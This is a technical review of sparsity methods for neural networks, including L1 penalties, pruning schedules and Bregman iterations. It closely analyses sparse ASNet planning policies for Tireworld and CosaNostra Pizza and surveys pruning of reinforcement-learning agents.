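The truncated gradient method of Langford and colleagues, designed for linear models with up to a billion inputs, takes K ordinary gradient steps and then thresholds the weights, shrinking them by K times the usual amount. Over K steps the random pushes partly cancel, so their total grows only with the square root of K, while the shrinkage grows with K. For σ = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, the two are equal at K = 100. The method can also leave weights above a chosen size alone, so that it doesn't shrink the important ones. Langford and colleagues prove that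 mild shrinkage reduces accuracy only slightly, but their proof requires a convex loss, so it doesn't cover networks with hidden layers.

Tsuruoka and colleagues handle gradient noise with a cumulative penalty. Their program records how much penalty each weight could have received since training began and how much it has actually received, then applies the whole difference at once. Suppose the penalty is 0.0001 per step and a weight has stayed at zero for 1,000 steps. It could have received a penalty of 0.1 but has received none, because it was already zero. If a noisy gradient then pushes it to 0.05, ordinary proximal updates would take 500 steps to return it to zero. The cumulative method removes the full 0.05 immediately and has 0.05 of unused penalty left to apply if the weight moves away from zero again.

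The three test tasks were dividing sentences into phrases, finding biomedical names and labelling parts of speech. The table gives the number of nonzero weights after 30 passes through the data, except in the last row, which shows a slower method that used the whole dataset for every update and ran for 124 to 161 passes. "Clipping" is the proximal step.

| Method | Phrases | Names | Parts of speech |
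|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient steps | 455,651 | 1,032,962 | 2,142,130 |
| Clipping | 87,792 | 279,886 | 323,199 |
| Cumulative penalty | 28,189 | 31,986 | 62,043 |
| Cumulative penalty, exponential decay | 23,584 | 25,965 | 51,857 |
| Whole-dataset method | 18,109 | 30,710 | 50,870 |

All five methods scored within 0.6 percentage points of one another on every task. Within each task they used the same penalty, but their counts of nonzero weights differed by a factor of 25 to 42. The penalty coefficient is therefore a poor guide to a model's size unless the optimiser is also known. These models have no hidden layers, so every method converges towards the same minimum. In a deeper network, the method can also affect which minimum training reaches.

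### Bregman iterations

Linearised Bregman iterations use soft thresholding in another way. Bungert, Roith and colleagues (2021), in *A Bregman Learning Framework for Sparse Neural Networks*, adapted them to neural networks from signal processing. The program stores a second number v for each weight. Gradient steps change only v, and soft thresholding turns v into the weight:

- new v = v − ηg
- new w = new v after soft thresholding by λ

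With λ = 1, a learning rate of 0.01 and v starting at zero, a constant task gradient of −0.1 raises v by 0.001 per step, so the weight stays at exactly zero for 1,000 steps and then starts to grow. If the gradient only fluctuates around zero with σ = 0.1, v typically moves about 0.1 from zero in 10,000 steps, far short of the threshold. The method thus averages out noise before a weight becomes nonzero. After that, only the task gradient acts on the weight, so it doesn't suffer the permanent shrinkage of ordinary L1. However, a weak but steady gradient will eventually push any weight over the threshold, so sparsity also depends on when training stops.

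*Linearized Bregman Iterations for Sparse Spiking Neural Networks* (Windhager, Moser and Lunglmayr, 2026) tested an Adam-like version of the method on networks whose units communicate in pulses. On two speech datasets and one of handwritten digits, it removed about half the weights, and accuracy was less than one percentage point below published results for Adam. It was sensitive to high learning rates, particularly with a scheduler that changed the rate during training. On one speech dataset, training began to diverge at the largest coefficient, λ = 10. Windhager et al. suspect the cause is the method's typically long stagnation phases, in which little appears to change.

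*Sparse Training of Neural Networks based on Multilevel Mirror Descent* (2026) extends this family of methods with a schedule for when weights can switch between zero and nonzero. The optimiser freezes the set of nonzero weights for a number of steps, trains only those weights, and then lets the set change again. Longer freezes gave sparser models with a small loss of accuracy.

### Raising the sparsity gradually

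Annealing starts with a dense network and tightens the sparsity requirement over time, because gradients early in training give little information about which connections the network will eventually need. A path through several layers may also never recover once all its weights are zero.

With an L1 penalty, the natural way to do this is to raise λ from zero. A falling learning rate counteracts this ramp, because the penalty moves a weight by λ times the learning rate at each step. If λ rises steadily from 0 to 0.01 while the learning rate falls steadily from 0.01 to 0, a useless weight of 0.5 takes 30,000 steps to reach zero, compared with 5,000 when both stay at their maximum. It would be better to finish the ramp before lowering the learning rate. Direct comparisons of ramped and constant L1 penalties are hard to find, so the case for ramps is mostly theoretical. Some evidence suggests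 that a strong penalty can ruin a run. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI penalised language models with a smooth approximation to the L0 norm. At high strengths, the models often switched off all their weights and stopped learning, so the team had to limit the penalty.

Gradual pruning sets the number of zeros directly and needs no penalty. Michael Zhu and Suyog Gupta popularised it in *To Prune, or Not to Prune* (2017). Their schedule removes the smallest weights at intervals, so that after a fraction p of the pruning period the sparsity is

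final sparsity × (1 − (1 − p)³)

For a final sparsity of 90%, the network is 52% sparse after a quarter of the period and 79% sparse after half. The schedule removes most of the weights early, when the network has many to spare, and makes only small cuts at the end.

Gao and colleagues use a stricter version of this approach. After every training step, they keep the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, keeping the same fraction in every matrix. The number of weights they keep falls linearly from all of them to the target over the first half of training, or over the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models.

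Zeroed weights still receive gradients, so they can return. But a weight that starts from zero at every step must grow larger than the smallest remaining weight in a single step, or the program zeroes it again. Langford and colleagues described this problem for rounding in 2008, and advised against rounding after every step when the learning rate is small. Gao and colleagues raise the learning rate as the network gets sparser. They multiply an ordinary schedule, with a short warm-up and then a decay, by 1/√L0, where L0 is the current number of nonzero weights, which gives a learning-rate curve shaped like a shark's fin. For a target of 1 weight in 1,000, the 1/√L0 factor has grown only about threefold when annealing is 90% complete, then reaches almost 32 times its starting value at the end.

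Their tests of single ingredients gave these results:

- Annealing brought no benefit at all without the change to the learning rate. The authors say only that sparser models need higher rates. The trap just described is a plausible reason, since a larger step gives a removed weight a better chance to return.
- Limiting the size of the gradients was essential for stable training. The warm-up, over the first 1% of training, was critical at high learning rates.
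- Guaranteeing every unit at least four nonzero weights, which was meant to stop units from dying, made the loss worse. The authors are not sure they would do it again.
- A programming error made the biases and the input and output tables go from dense to sparse in a short burst midway through training. Correcting it made the models very slightly worse, so they left it in.

The evidence on how slowly to anneal is mixed. Gao and colleagues write that annealing over a large part of training helps substantially, but that some schedules that dropped within the first few steps reached a similar final loss. They changed settings between experiments and caution against comparing numbers across them. At every level of sparsity they tried, the smooth L0 penalty gave a slightly higher loss than keeping the largest weights.

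### Experiments that change only the schedule

Few experiments vary the learning-rate schedule while holding the penalty fixed, and the ones below all use classifiers or language models, not policies that control an agent. The oldest may be the cleanest. In it, Tsuruoka and colleagues compared exponential decay with a schedule that divides the starting rate by 1 plus the number of passes completed, using the same cumulative penalty for both. Exponential decay left 16% to 19% fewer nonzero weights on all three tasks. They thought the other schedule lowered the rate too fast at first and too slowly later, and a calculation supports this. With the decay factor of 0.85 per pass that they recommend and the same starting rate, exponential decay lets the penalty move a weight about 1.8 times as far in total over 30 passes, and it ends at about a quarter of the other schedule's rate.

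Kolb and colleagues ran the most informative recent test, although they split weights into four factors instead of using a plain L1 penalty. They trained an image classifier three times with the same penalty coefficient and the same high starting learning rate. At a constant rate, the network became sparse but did poorly on new images. When they cut the rate in sudden stages, sparsity emerged during the high-rate phase and accuracy improved after the cut. Smooth decay along a cosine curve made the network both sparse and accurate. In a smaller network, a low rate throughout produced no sparsity, but accuracy matched that of a network trained at a high rate, which had 99.4% of its weights at zero. Good accuracy therefore does not show that the rate was high enough for the penalty to work. The best starting rates were just below the point where training became unstable.

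Bregman iterations may depend less on the schedule. Windhager and colleagues repeated their runs at a constant learning rate and found nearly the same number of nonzero weights. This fits the method, which thresholds by λ rather than ηλ, so its zeros don't depend on a small final step. But they also lowered the starting rate by a factor of 2 to 25, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the schedule.

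Learning-rate decay can also help a network whose zeros are already fixed. *Straight to Zero* (2025) trained language models of 610 million parameters in which a random selection of weights stayed at zero throughout. Lowering the learning rate to zero gave a lower loss than stopping at a tenth of the peak rate, and the advantage grew with the share of weights held at zero.

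## Two planning policies reduced to a few equations

Toyer and colleagues trained two planning policies using an L1 penalty and a falling learning rate. The first drives a car across a road network, and the second delivers a pizza. Both policies are short enough to print in full, so readers can recompute their decisions from the printed constants instead of taking the interpretation on trust.

### Driving with few spare tyres

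In Triangle Tireworld, a standard test problem for planning programs, a car has to get from one corner of a triangular road network to another. Every move has a 50% chance of giving it a flat tyre. A car with a flat can't move until it changes the tyre, which it can do only at a location that still has a spare. Every location on the outside edges of the triangle starts with a spare, those on the inside edge have none, and some of those in the interior have one.

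Each arrival at a place without a spare carries a 50% chance of getting stuck, so a route with ten such stops succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts. The best policy takes the longest route, along the outside edges.

Toyer and colleagues trained an ordinary ASNet on maps of sizes 1 to 3 and tested it on sizes 4 to 20. It reached the goal in all 30 runs on each of the 17 test maps, taking about 118 actions per run on the largest. With a three-hour limit, four configurations of conventional search planners never reached the goal on a map larger than size 12. These planners start from scratch on every map, and their heuristics do not account for the risk of a flat tyre.

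### A network laid out like the problem

A planning problem has a list of facts, each true or false, such as "the car is at location 3", and a list of actions, such as "move from location 3 to location 4". An ASNet alternates between action layers, which have one module (a small group of units) for every action, and proposition layers, which have one module for every fact. The module for an action takes its inputs from the facts that the action requires or changes, and the module for a fact takes its inputs from the actions that require or change it.

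Modules of the same type in a layer share their weights, but some locations have more roads than others, so the number of inputs to a fact's module varies. The network handles this by max-pooling, which passes on only the largest value from all the modules of one type. Moves that leave a location and moves that arrive there have separate pools. Skip connections also give a module the output of its counterpart in the previous layer of the same kind. *Action Schema Networks* (Toyer, Trevizan and colleagues, 2017) first described the design, without skip connections and with only one pool for both directions. The sparse Tireworld policy uses both skip connections and separate pools.

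The default network has three action layers and two proposition layers. Each module outputs 16 numbers, except in the last layer, where each action's module outputs a single score. The program ignores actions that are impossible in the current situation and, in the main tests, takes the highest-scoring action that remains.

This description is enough to reproduce the total of 7,634 parameters. For example, a move involves four facts: the car is at the start of the road, the road exists, the tyre is not flat, and the car is at the end of the road. In the second action layer, each fact supplies 16 numbers and the skip connection supplies another 16, for 80 inputs. With 16 outputs and 16 biases, all the move modules together have 80 × 16 + 16 = 1,296 parameters. The same arithmetic for the other modules gives the middle column of this table.

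| Layer | Parameters in the ordinary policy | Nonzero parameters in the sparse policy |
|---|---|---|
| First action layer | 416 | 1 |
| First proposition layer | 1,856 | 2 |
| Second action layer | 2,336 | 1 |
| Second proposition layer | 2,880 | 3 |
| Third action layer | 146 | 1 |
| Total | 7,634 | 8 |

### The recipe

Both versions learned by imitating a search planner on the small training maps. The training data included the situations the network itself got into and those the planner would have gone through from there to the goal.

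The ordinary network trained for two hours with Adam at a fixed learning rate of 0.001. It had a weak L2 penalty, with a coefficient of 0.0002, and dropout, which switches off a random tenth of the units at each training step. For the sparse version, Toyer and colleagues made these changes:

- They removed the L2 penalty and dropout.
- They added an L1 penalty with λ = 0.01.
- They trained for eight hours.
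- They started the learning rate at 0.01, cut it to 0.001 after 30 epochs and to 0.0001 after 40.

An epoch is one round of collecting situations and training on them. At the default of 700 updates per epoch, the high-rate phase lasts 21,000 updates, which should be ample time for useless weights to shrink before the rate falls.

### Eight numbers

The surviving network computes the following quantities, with short names in place of the original symbols. It also applies a fixed function, the ELU, between layers, but this has no effect here because the ELU leaves positive numbers unchanged and every number here is positive.

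- C(x) = 15.76 for every location x with a spare
- P(x) = 0.81 × C(x) + 0.02, or just 0.02 if x has no spare
- M(x→y) = 0.46 × P(y) for every road from x to y
- Q(x) = 0.35 × P(x) + 0.44 × (the largest M among the roads out of x) + 6.45
- score for moving from x to y = 1.12 × Q(y)
- score for changing a tyre = 0

Suppose location y has a spare and a road to another location with a spare. Then P is 0.81 × 15.76 + 0.02 = 12.79 for both locations, and M for the road between them is 0.46 × 12.79 = 5.88. Q(y) is therefore 0.35 × 12.79 + 0.44 × 5.88 + 6.45 = 13.51, and driving to y scores 1.12 × 13.51 = 15.13. There are only four possible cases:

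| The destination | P | Q | Score for moving there |
|---|---|---|---|
| has a spare and leads to another | 12.79 | 13.51 | 15.13 |
| has a spare but leads to none | 12.79 | 10.93 | 12.24 |
| has no spare but leads to one | 0.02 | 9.04 | 10.13 |
| has no spare and leads to none | 0.02 | 6.46 | 7.24 |

The whole policy thus simplifies further, to a rule that a person can apply without a computer. A move scores 7.24, plus 5.00 if the destination has a spare, plus 2.89 if the destination leads to a spare.

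One of the eight numbers, the constant 6.45, does not affect which action is chosen. Without it, the lowest score for a move would be about 0.01, still above 0, and the moves would rank the same. The constant remained because training works on probabilities, which are proportional to e raised to the score. With scores of 0.01 and 0, a move to a place with no spare there or beyond would be only about as probable as a needless tyre change. A lead of 7.24 makes it about 1,400 times as probable.

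The weights are also larger than they need to be. The network uses 15.76 only after multiplying it by 0.81, so replacing both numbers with 3.57 would leave every score essentially unchanged and cut the policy's L1 norm from 25.4 to 16.0. Either training stopped well short of the minimum, or the program did not penalise biases, even though the written formula includes them. The second explanation would fit the two largest numbers, 15.76 and 6.45, both being biases. It would also mean that the L1 penalty affected the size of the constants less than the formula suggests.

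### Why the rule works on maps of every size

Along the outside edge, the next location has a spare and leads to another location with a spare, so driving there scores 15.1. Turning into the interior scores at most 12.2 unless that route also offers two spares in a row. Toyer and colleagues compared the rule with drawings of the three smallest maps and concluded that it keeps the car on the outside edge. Larger maps repeat the same pattern, so the argument covers all of them, although it rests on inspecting the pattern rather than on a written-out induction. The last move needs a separate check because the goal leads nowhere. Moving there scores at most 12.2, which is enough as long as no other road from the last location scores higher.

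The policy needs no extra rule for flat tyres. A car with a flat can't move, so changing the tyre, which scores 0, is its only option. The problem definition also allows the car to change a good tyre, which would waste the spare. The policy never does this while a move is available, because every move scores at least 7.2.

The equations also show when the policy would fail. None of them contains the position of the goal, the state of the tyres or anything the car has done so far, so every road on a given map keeps the same score for the whole trip. If the goal were moved to a different corner, the car would still drive the same route.

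For the same reason, the policy depends on one-way roads. If the roads were two-way, a car at the third location on the edge could go back to the second or on to the fourth, and the policy would score both moves 15.1. The test program breaks ties by the alphabetical order of the action names, so the car would go back. In the successful run that Toyer and colleagues plotted, the car goes from the third location to the fourth, as expected if the roads are one-way.

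The policy also depends on always choosing the highest-scoring action. If the program sampled actions according to their probabilities, a car choosing between roads with scores of 15.13 and 12.24 would take the wrong one about once in 19 times. The ordinary policy reached the goal in every test run even when Toyer and colleagues sampled its actions this way. The sparse policy probably gives its highest-scoring action a lower probability than the ordinary policy does, possibly because the L1 penalty shrinks its weights.

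### Delivering a pizza past toll booths

In CosaNostra Pizza, a car collects a pizza from a shop, drives through a chain of toll booths to a customer, unloads the pizza and returns to the shop. At each booth, the car can use one step to pay the operator or drive through without paying. An unpaid operator has a 50% chance of crushing the car the next time it passes. The best policy is to pay every operator on the way out and none on the way back. With ten booths, this takes 34 actions.

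Toyer and colleagues trained ten networks for one hour each with λ = 0.02 and kept the sparsest one that could solve the test problems. Its equations, again with short names, use the ELU function f, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns a negative number x into eˣ − 1. Because f always rises with x, applying it to two numbers never changes which is larger.

- L(x→y) = f(−1.31 × (times the car has left booth x for y) + 0.28 × (1 if the car must finish at y, otherwise 0) + 3.22)
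- T(x) = f(−1.10 × (times the car has paid at x) − 0.61 × (1 if booth x is open, otherwise 0) + 1.29)
- P(x) = f(0.40 × (largest L out of x) − 1.46 × (largest L into x) − 1.48 × T(x) + 4.98)
- Q(x) = f(3.60 × P(x))

The last layer turns these into scores for the actions:

- leaving booth x for y: 1.25 × Q(x) − 1.07 × Q(y)
- leaving the shop or the customer's house: 0
- paying the operator: 4.99
- loading the pizza at x: −0.65 × Q(x) + 4.71
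- unloading the pizza at x: 0.66 × Q(x) − 4.74

The equations contain 18 constants. By the same calculation as before, an ordinary network for this problem would have 18,629 parameters, so about one parameter in 1,000 remained in both problems.

The second policy is much harder to understand than the first. It relies on counts of past actions, its scores change throughout the trip, and several of its constants are negative. No one-line rule is obvious from the equations, and a person would need paper to simulate the policy.

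### Checking the proof

Toyer and colleagues prove that when the car is carrying the pizza to the customer and has just paid at a booth in the middle of the chain, this policy scores driving on to the next booth higher than going back to the previous one.

Both scores contain the same term for the current booth, 1.25 × Q, so it cancels. This leaves −1.07 × Q for each destination, so the car ranks the destination with the lower Q first. Since f always rises, the destination with the lower P also has the lower Q. The comparison therefore depends only on the three terms in P: roads out, roads in and payment.

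The proof sets the road terms to zero on both sides because each pool contains at least one road the car has not yet used. This omits two of the constants in L. An unused road has L = 3.22, and a road back to the shop has L = 3.50 because the car must finish there. The proof still holds, because in most of the chain the value is 3.22 on both sides and cancels. When the previous booth is the one nearest the shop, the values don't cancel, but its P is 0.40 × 0.28 = 0.11 higher, which makes going back even less attractive.

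Only payment is left to consider. The car has not paid at the next booth, so the variable part of T is 0 there. At the previous booth it has paid once and the booth is open, which gives −1.10 − 0.61 = −1.71. The printed proof has −2.81, which looks like an arithmetic error (it would be right if the car had paid twice). Both numbers are below 0, so T is higher at the next booth in either case. Since T enters P with a negative weight, P is lower at the next booth and the car drives in the right direction.

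The conclusion holds despite both mistakes. But the people who built the network made them in a proof of about a page, which suggests that checking by hand is already unreliable with 18 constants.

### The rest of the trip

Choosing the right direction is only one of the things a successful policy must do. Toyer and colleagues leave the others to the reader, including the question of why the car doesn't pick the pizza up again after delivering it. The printed constants are enough to answer them. This table gives the scores at a booth with at least two others on the shop's side and one on the customer's side:

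| Situation | Pay | Drive towards the customer | Drive towards the shop | Unload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Way out, not yet paid | 4.99 | −0.12 | −8.80 | −5.17 |
| Way out, already paid | 4.99 | 10.03 | 1.34 | 0.19 |
| Way back | 4.99 | 4.60 | 9.95 | not possible |

The car pays once, drives on, and passes the booth without paying on the return journey. Paying always scores 4.99, so the car drives on only when driving scores more. Before the payment, T is 1.29, which keeps Q low for the current booth and holds down the score for leaving it. Afterwards, T falls to −0.34, Q rises, and driving on scores more than paying. On the way back, roads the car has already used have a lower L, which steers it towards unused ones.

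At the two ends of the chain, some pools have no members because the shop and the customer's house have no toll operator. Counting an empty pool as zero, as in the Tireworld policy, gives these results:

- At the shop, loading the pizza scores 4.94 and leaving scores 0, so the car loads first.
- At the customer's house, unloading scores 0.47 and leaving scores 0, so the car unloads.
- After that, loading the pizza again scores −0.42, so the car leaves without it.

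The margins are smaller at the first and last booths, but the choices are still correct. On the return journey, for example, when the car is at the booth nearest the customer, the next booth scores 9.95 and going back to the house scores 9.50. Rounding the constants to two decimals can't reverse that gap.

This check covers chains of three or more booths. With two booths, the corresponding scores are 9.52 and 9.50, too close to tell which is higher when the constants are rounded. The training problems had one to five booths, but all the test problems had at least six, so success on them is not evidence about the two-booth case.

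Each score depends only on the car's present location and its neighbours, so checking a few local situations is enough to verify the policy for chains of any length. This benefit comes from sharing weights, and a small weight count alone would not provide it.

### Knowledge outside the constants

The nine numbers of the MountainCar policy and the rule for using them completely describe what it does. The Tireworld policy also relies on a good deal of knowledge about the problem that is built into the surrounding program, so its eight numbers are not a complete description.

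The clearest case is the first constant, 15.76. The network never reads an input that shows where the spares are. Before it runs, a separate program lists the possible actions, leaving out tyre changes at locations that have no spare at the start. The network therefore has a tyre-change module only where there is a spare, and that module's constant output marks the location. If the program listed a tyre change everywhere, P would be 12.79 at every location and every move to a place with an onward road would score 15.13, so the policy could no longer distinguish safe roads from dangerous ones.

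That dependence could be removed while keeping the count at eight. The network has an input for whether a location has a spare, and a weight of 15.76 on that input could replace the constant.

The list of available actions also enforces the rule for flat tyres by excluding every move until the tyre is changed. The wiring encodes which roads lead where, so no weight needs to represent the map. To understand the policy, a reader needs the problem definition and the way the program lists actions, as well as the equations. The definition fits on half a page, so there is still little to read, but the weight count doesn't reflect this extra material.

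The wiring also limits what a policy can compute, because information moves only one step per layer along a chain of related facts and actions. Toyer and colleagues tested this with a robot that must choose between two one-way corridors, only one of which leads to the goal. When the network had at least as many proposition layers as the corridor had locations, the robot succeeded in all 30 runs. With fewer layers, it succeeded in 14, about as often as it would by guessing.

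To get around this limit, the ordinary networks receive two kinds of hint: actions that a conventional planning method marks as likely to be necessary for reaching the goal, and counts of how often the agent has taken each action. The ordinary ASNet solved 7 of the 17 CosaNostra test problems with neither kind of hint, and all 17 with either kind alone. The sparse CosaNostra policy uses the counts but not the planner's hints, and the sparse Tireworld policy uses neither.

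### Single runs and the best of ten

The recipe changed the penalty, dropout, training time and learning rate together. Toyer and colleagues report separate tests of the pooling method, skip connections, number of layers and hints, but not of the parts of the sparse recipe. The result shows that the combination can work, but not how much the schedule contributed or whether eight hours at a constant learning rate would have produced the same eight numbers. The second policy doesn't help separate the causes, since it had a higher λ and an eighth of the training time. It may not have completed the schedule either, because the learning rate falls after a set number of epochs and an hour may have been too short to reach them.

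Keeping the sparsest of ten networks is a sensible way to get a readable policy, but a poor way to estimate how sparse such policies usually are. The lowest of ten random results falls, on average, at about the 9th percentile of all possible results, so most runs would leave more than 18 constants. Toyer and colleagues don't give the counts for the other nine networks or say how many failed. They also used the test problems to choose the network, so its success on those problems is not independent evidence that it works. The hand check above is better evidence, at least for chains of three or more booths.

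Neither description of a sparse policy gives the cut-off below which a weight counted as zero. Some cut-off was almost certainly necessary, since Adam rarely leaves a weight at exactly zero. The smallest constant printed for the Tireworld policy is 0.02, and a final learning rate of 0.0001 should leave most useless weights far below that. The count of eight therefore probably doesn't depend much on the cut-off, but confirming this would require the distribution of the raw weights.

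Toyer and colleagues present the sparse policy as a way to understand how ASNets generalise from small maps to large ones. However, it is a different network from the ordinary 7,634-parameter policy and was trained separately. Both policies take the same route around the edge, but the ordinary one may work out that route differently. A network with only one proposition layer also solved all 17 Tireworld test problems, which suggests that more than one method works. Reading the sparse policy explains only that policy, so a developer who wants to benefit from the explanation has to deploy the sparse policy.

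No one seems to have replicated either policy, and formal verification remains a suggestion. Toyer and colleagues expected that small policies would be easier to translate for an automatic solver to check. Such a solver takes the policy and a specification as mathematical constraints, then searches for a situation in which the policy violates the specification. If it proves that none exists, the policy is correct for that specification. Verification would be easy on a single Tireworld map, because the scores never change. A proof for maps of every size would also need a formal account of how larger maps are built from smaller ones.

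Both problems suit the method unusually well because each has a simple trick that solves every instance. Toyer and colleagues acknowledge that some policies won't become sparse enough to interpret easily. In their main experiments, they tested ordinary ASNets on seven problem types, and they printed sparse policies for two.

Blocksworld, in which an agent rearranges towers of blocks, would be a harder and more useful test. An ordinary ASNet with the default settings solved all 30 problems in the main Blocksworld test. When Toyer and colleagues tried the same settings on a much larger set, some of the trained networks failed on a small proportion of the problems. In some cases the agent got stuck in a loop because the top few blocks of every tower looked right while blocks further down were out of place. A larger network with more training then solved all 18,300 problems, though they point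 out that this still doesn't prove it will always succeed. A readable policy might reveal rare failures like these before anyone runs a test, but Toyer and colleagues did not report a sparse policy for Blocksworld.

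## Controlled experiments on game and control agents: how many weights can go

The planning networks of Toyer and colleagues needed only 8 and 18 parameters, partly because they reuse every weight across the whole map. Most agents trained by reinforcement learning share weights only in the layers that process images, or not at all. Studies of these agents usually report the percentage of weights removed, but anyone who wants to read the policy needs to know how many weights remain.

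### L1 on two small games

Davelouis and colleagues trained Q-networks to play simplified versions of the Atari games Breakout and Space Invaders. A Q-network estimates the long-run reward of each action, and the agent normally takes the action with the highest estimate. The Breakout network has 400 inputs and 1,600 hidden units, which gives 640,000 hidden-layer weights. The Space Invaders network has 1,080,000.

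They used the L1 penalty only to choose which connections to keep, with the cut-off at the average magnitude. They then trained a network with only those connections for another 5 million steps. About 58,000 hidden-layer weights remained in Breakout and 108,000 in Space Invaders. These counts follow from the 91% target, so they don't show the most that L1 could remove.

Over 30 trials, the L1 network scored about as well as the dense one in both games, and better than a network with randomly placed connections. L1 therefore produced a useful pattern of connections. The comparison in Space Invaders slightly favours L1 because its network kept about 11% more connections than the random one.

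The advantage disappeared when the hidden weights stayed at random values and only the output layer was trained. The L1 pattern then did worse than a random one in Breakout and about the same in Space Invaders. This may be because L1 keeps a connection when a particular weight on it is useful, and a random weight on the same connection may not be useful.

Even the sparse Breakout network has about 36 inputs for each of its 1,600 hidden units, far too many for a person to follow.

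### A few active units in Pong

Some agents use very few units without any sparsity penalty. In *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Norton, 2026), the layers that process the image keep their random starting weights, and only the later layers learn. The first later layer has 64 units. In the table, a unit counts as active if its average output exceeds 0.01.

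| Game | Active units with random image layers | Active units with trained image layers |
|---|---|---|
| Pong, deterministic | 1–3 | 58–64 |
| Pong, with random repeats of the last action | 3–11 | 63–64 |
| Breakout | 17–26 | 52–59 |
| Space Invaders | 42 | 61 |

An agent can win a deterministic game by memorising a sequence of actions, so the second row is a better guide to what reacting to the ball requires. The abstract gives a range of 5 to 11 for that case, but a separate run with a fixed repeat rate had only three active units.

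A policy with few active units can still have many weights. Each unit takes 3,136 image features as input, so three units have about 9,400 weights and eleven have about 34,500. The random image layers have another 78,000. Norton points out that a program can regenerate the weights in these layers from a single random seed, which means the policy takes little storage. But this doesn't make the policy easier to read, because every decision still passes through the random weights.

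Switching off the inactive units left the Pong scores almost unchanged, which supports the counts. Switching off the active units reduced every Pong agent's score to −21, the worst possible. This is weaker evidence, because it cuts the later layers off from the screen. After 5 million training steps, agents still played at about random level, so this test could hardly have lowered their scores. A score of −21 at that stage is therefore little evidence for Norton's claim that the agent already depended on a few units.

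### Pruning simulated robots during training

In *Online Training and Pruning of Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks*, Guenter and Sideris (2025) removed whole units from the controllers of four simulated robots. During training, a random gate switches each unit on or off. The program learns how often each gate should be open, with a penalty on network size, and deletes units whose gates are almost always closed.

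They started from a very wide policy with an extra network that learns useful features by predicting the robot's next observation. The table compares this policy with their most heavily pruned one and with an ordinary policy without the feature network. Parameter counts include only the parameters needed to run the policy after training, and scores are in brackets.

| Robot | Wide policy | Most heavily pruned policy | Ordinary policy |
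|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 924,000 (3,699) | 8,000 (3,470) | 71,000 (3,197) |
| HalfCheetah | 1,286,000 (17,299) | 21,000 (13,593) | 74,000 (12,757) |
| Ant | 1,057,000 (7,608) | 41,000 (5,829) | 100,000 (4,974) |
| Walker2D | 934,000 (5,490) | 50,000 (4,803) | 74,000 (3,998) |

Pruning removed 99.1% of the parameters for Hopper and lowered the score by 6%. For Ant, it removed 96.1% and lowered the score by 23%. The pruned policies all beat the ordinary ones, but the feature network probably accounts for part of the improvement. Each score is the best evaluation from the last fifth of training, so typical performance would be somewhat lower.

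### Sparse policies and small datasets

Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent on a fixed set of recorded experience. A large network can memorise a small dataset instead of learning a rule that works in new situations, and sparsity limits this. In *Sparse-Reg*, Arnob, Fujimoto and Precup (2025) scored each weight by its magnitude times the magnitude of its gradient, which estimates how much removing the weight would change the loss. They kept the highest-scoring weights and repeated the selection every 5,000 updates for the first 200,000 updates.

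The HalfCheetah experiment varied both sparsity and the amount of data. The policy network has two hidden layers of 256 units, with about 71,000 weights in total before pruning. The column headings give the approximate number of weights left, and the entries are average scores over five runs.

| Recorded steps | 700 weights (99% sparse) | 3,600 (95%) | 18,000 (75%) | 36,000 (50%) | 57,000 (20%) |
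|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 109 | 2,454 | −323 | −17 | −183 |
| 10,000 | 290 | 8,522 | 92 | −280 | −280 |
| 50,000 | 52 | 9,939 | 10,645 | 8,538 | 6,686 |
| 100,000 | 544 | 10,574 | 11,117 | 10,988 | 10,728 |

With 10,000 recorded steps, the policy with 3,600 weights learned to run, but the larger ones did not. With 100,000 steps, policies with more than 3,600 weights differed little. The best sparsity therefore depends on the amount of data as well as the task.

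With 5,000 recorded steps, a small dense network with hidden layers of 64 units scored only 181, even though it had about 5,600 weights and the 95% sparse policy had 3,600. Choosing which weights to keep from a larger network evidently helped.

Arnob and colleagues also compared their method with an L1 penalty in behaviour cloning on 50,000 recorded steps. L1 reduced overfitting but did not prevent it, and their method had the lowest error on held-out data.

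### What makes reinforcement learning different

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the training data shift as the policy changes. A Breakout agent that can barely return the ball rarely sees a wall with most of its bricks gone. A connection that matters only at that stage looks useless early in training, and a penalty may remove it before the agent gets that far.

In *RLx2*, Tan, Hu and colleagues (2022) found that a fixed pattern of sparse connections could represent a successful policy but was not good enough for discovering one. They took the pattern from a sparse agent trained on Ant and kept it unchanged while training new agents. Agents that imitated an expert did almost as well as a dense network. Agents that learned from reward did clearly worse, whereas a sparse agent that could keep changing its connections matched the dense one.

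The training targets also move. Many agents have two kinds of network: an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts long-run reward and guides the actor's training. The critic's target is usually the reward just received plus its own discounted prediction for the next situation, so its errors feed into later targets. If the network adds an error of size e each time and the discount factor is 0.99, the total error settles at

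e/(1 − 0.99) = 100e

If the target includes three real rewards before the prediction, the total is e/(1 − 0.99³), or about 34e. Tan and colleagues used such targets after an early phase of training. These targets raised the sparse agents' average score to almost 100% of the dense score, from 88% with one-step targets.

Noise in the gradients makes it hard to tell which connections are useful. In *The State of Sparse Training in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Graesser, Evci and colleagues (2022) divided the average gradient of each weight by its standard deviation across the examples in a batch. The mean ratio over all weights could be as low as 0.01. At that ratio, averaging over a batch of 256 examples shrinks the noise 16-fold but still leaves it about six times as large as the signal. The ratio was lower in sparser networks, and lower in actors than in critics. This noise may explain why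 choosing new connections by gradient size, which works well for image classifiers, was usually little better than choosing them at random.

Actors tolerate more sparsity than critics. Graesser and colleagues fixed the total number of parameters and varied the actor's share, which is normally about a third. Cutting that share to 10% rarely hurt performance, but leaving the critic with only 10% to 20% of the parameters hurt performance badly. If the total were a tenth of the usual size for HalfCheetah, an actor with a 10% share would have about 2,200 parameters.

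The agent doesn't use the critic after training, so a reader can ignore it. No part of a Q-network can be ignored in this way, because the same weights predict reward and determine the action. A Q-network has to estimate how good each action is, while an actor only has to favour the right one.

### Earlier pruning results

Graesser and colleagues tested four ways of obtaining sparse networks on control problems, simulated robots and 15 Atari games. They found that agents can generally lose 80% to 90% of their weights with little loss of reward, a result later work often cites. Results varied by task, and in the Atari game Qbert no method matched the standard dense network at any sparsity they tried.

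At 90% sparsity, the Q-network for CartPole, a pole-balancing task, would keep about 27,000 of its 265,000 weights. An actor for Hopper would keep about 7,000 of 70,000. The standard Atari network has at least 1.7 million weights, so about 170,000 or more would remain.

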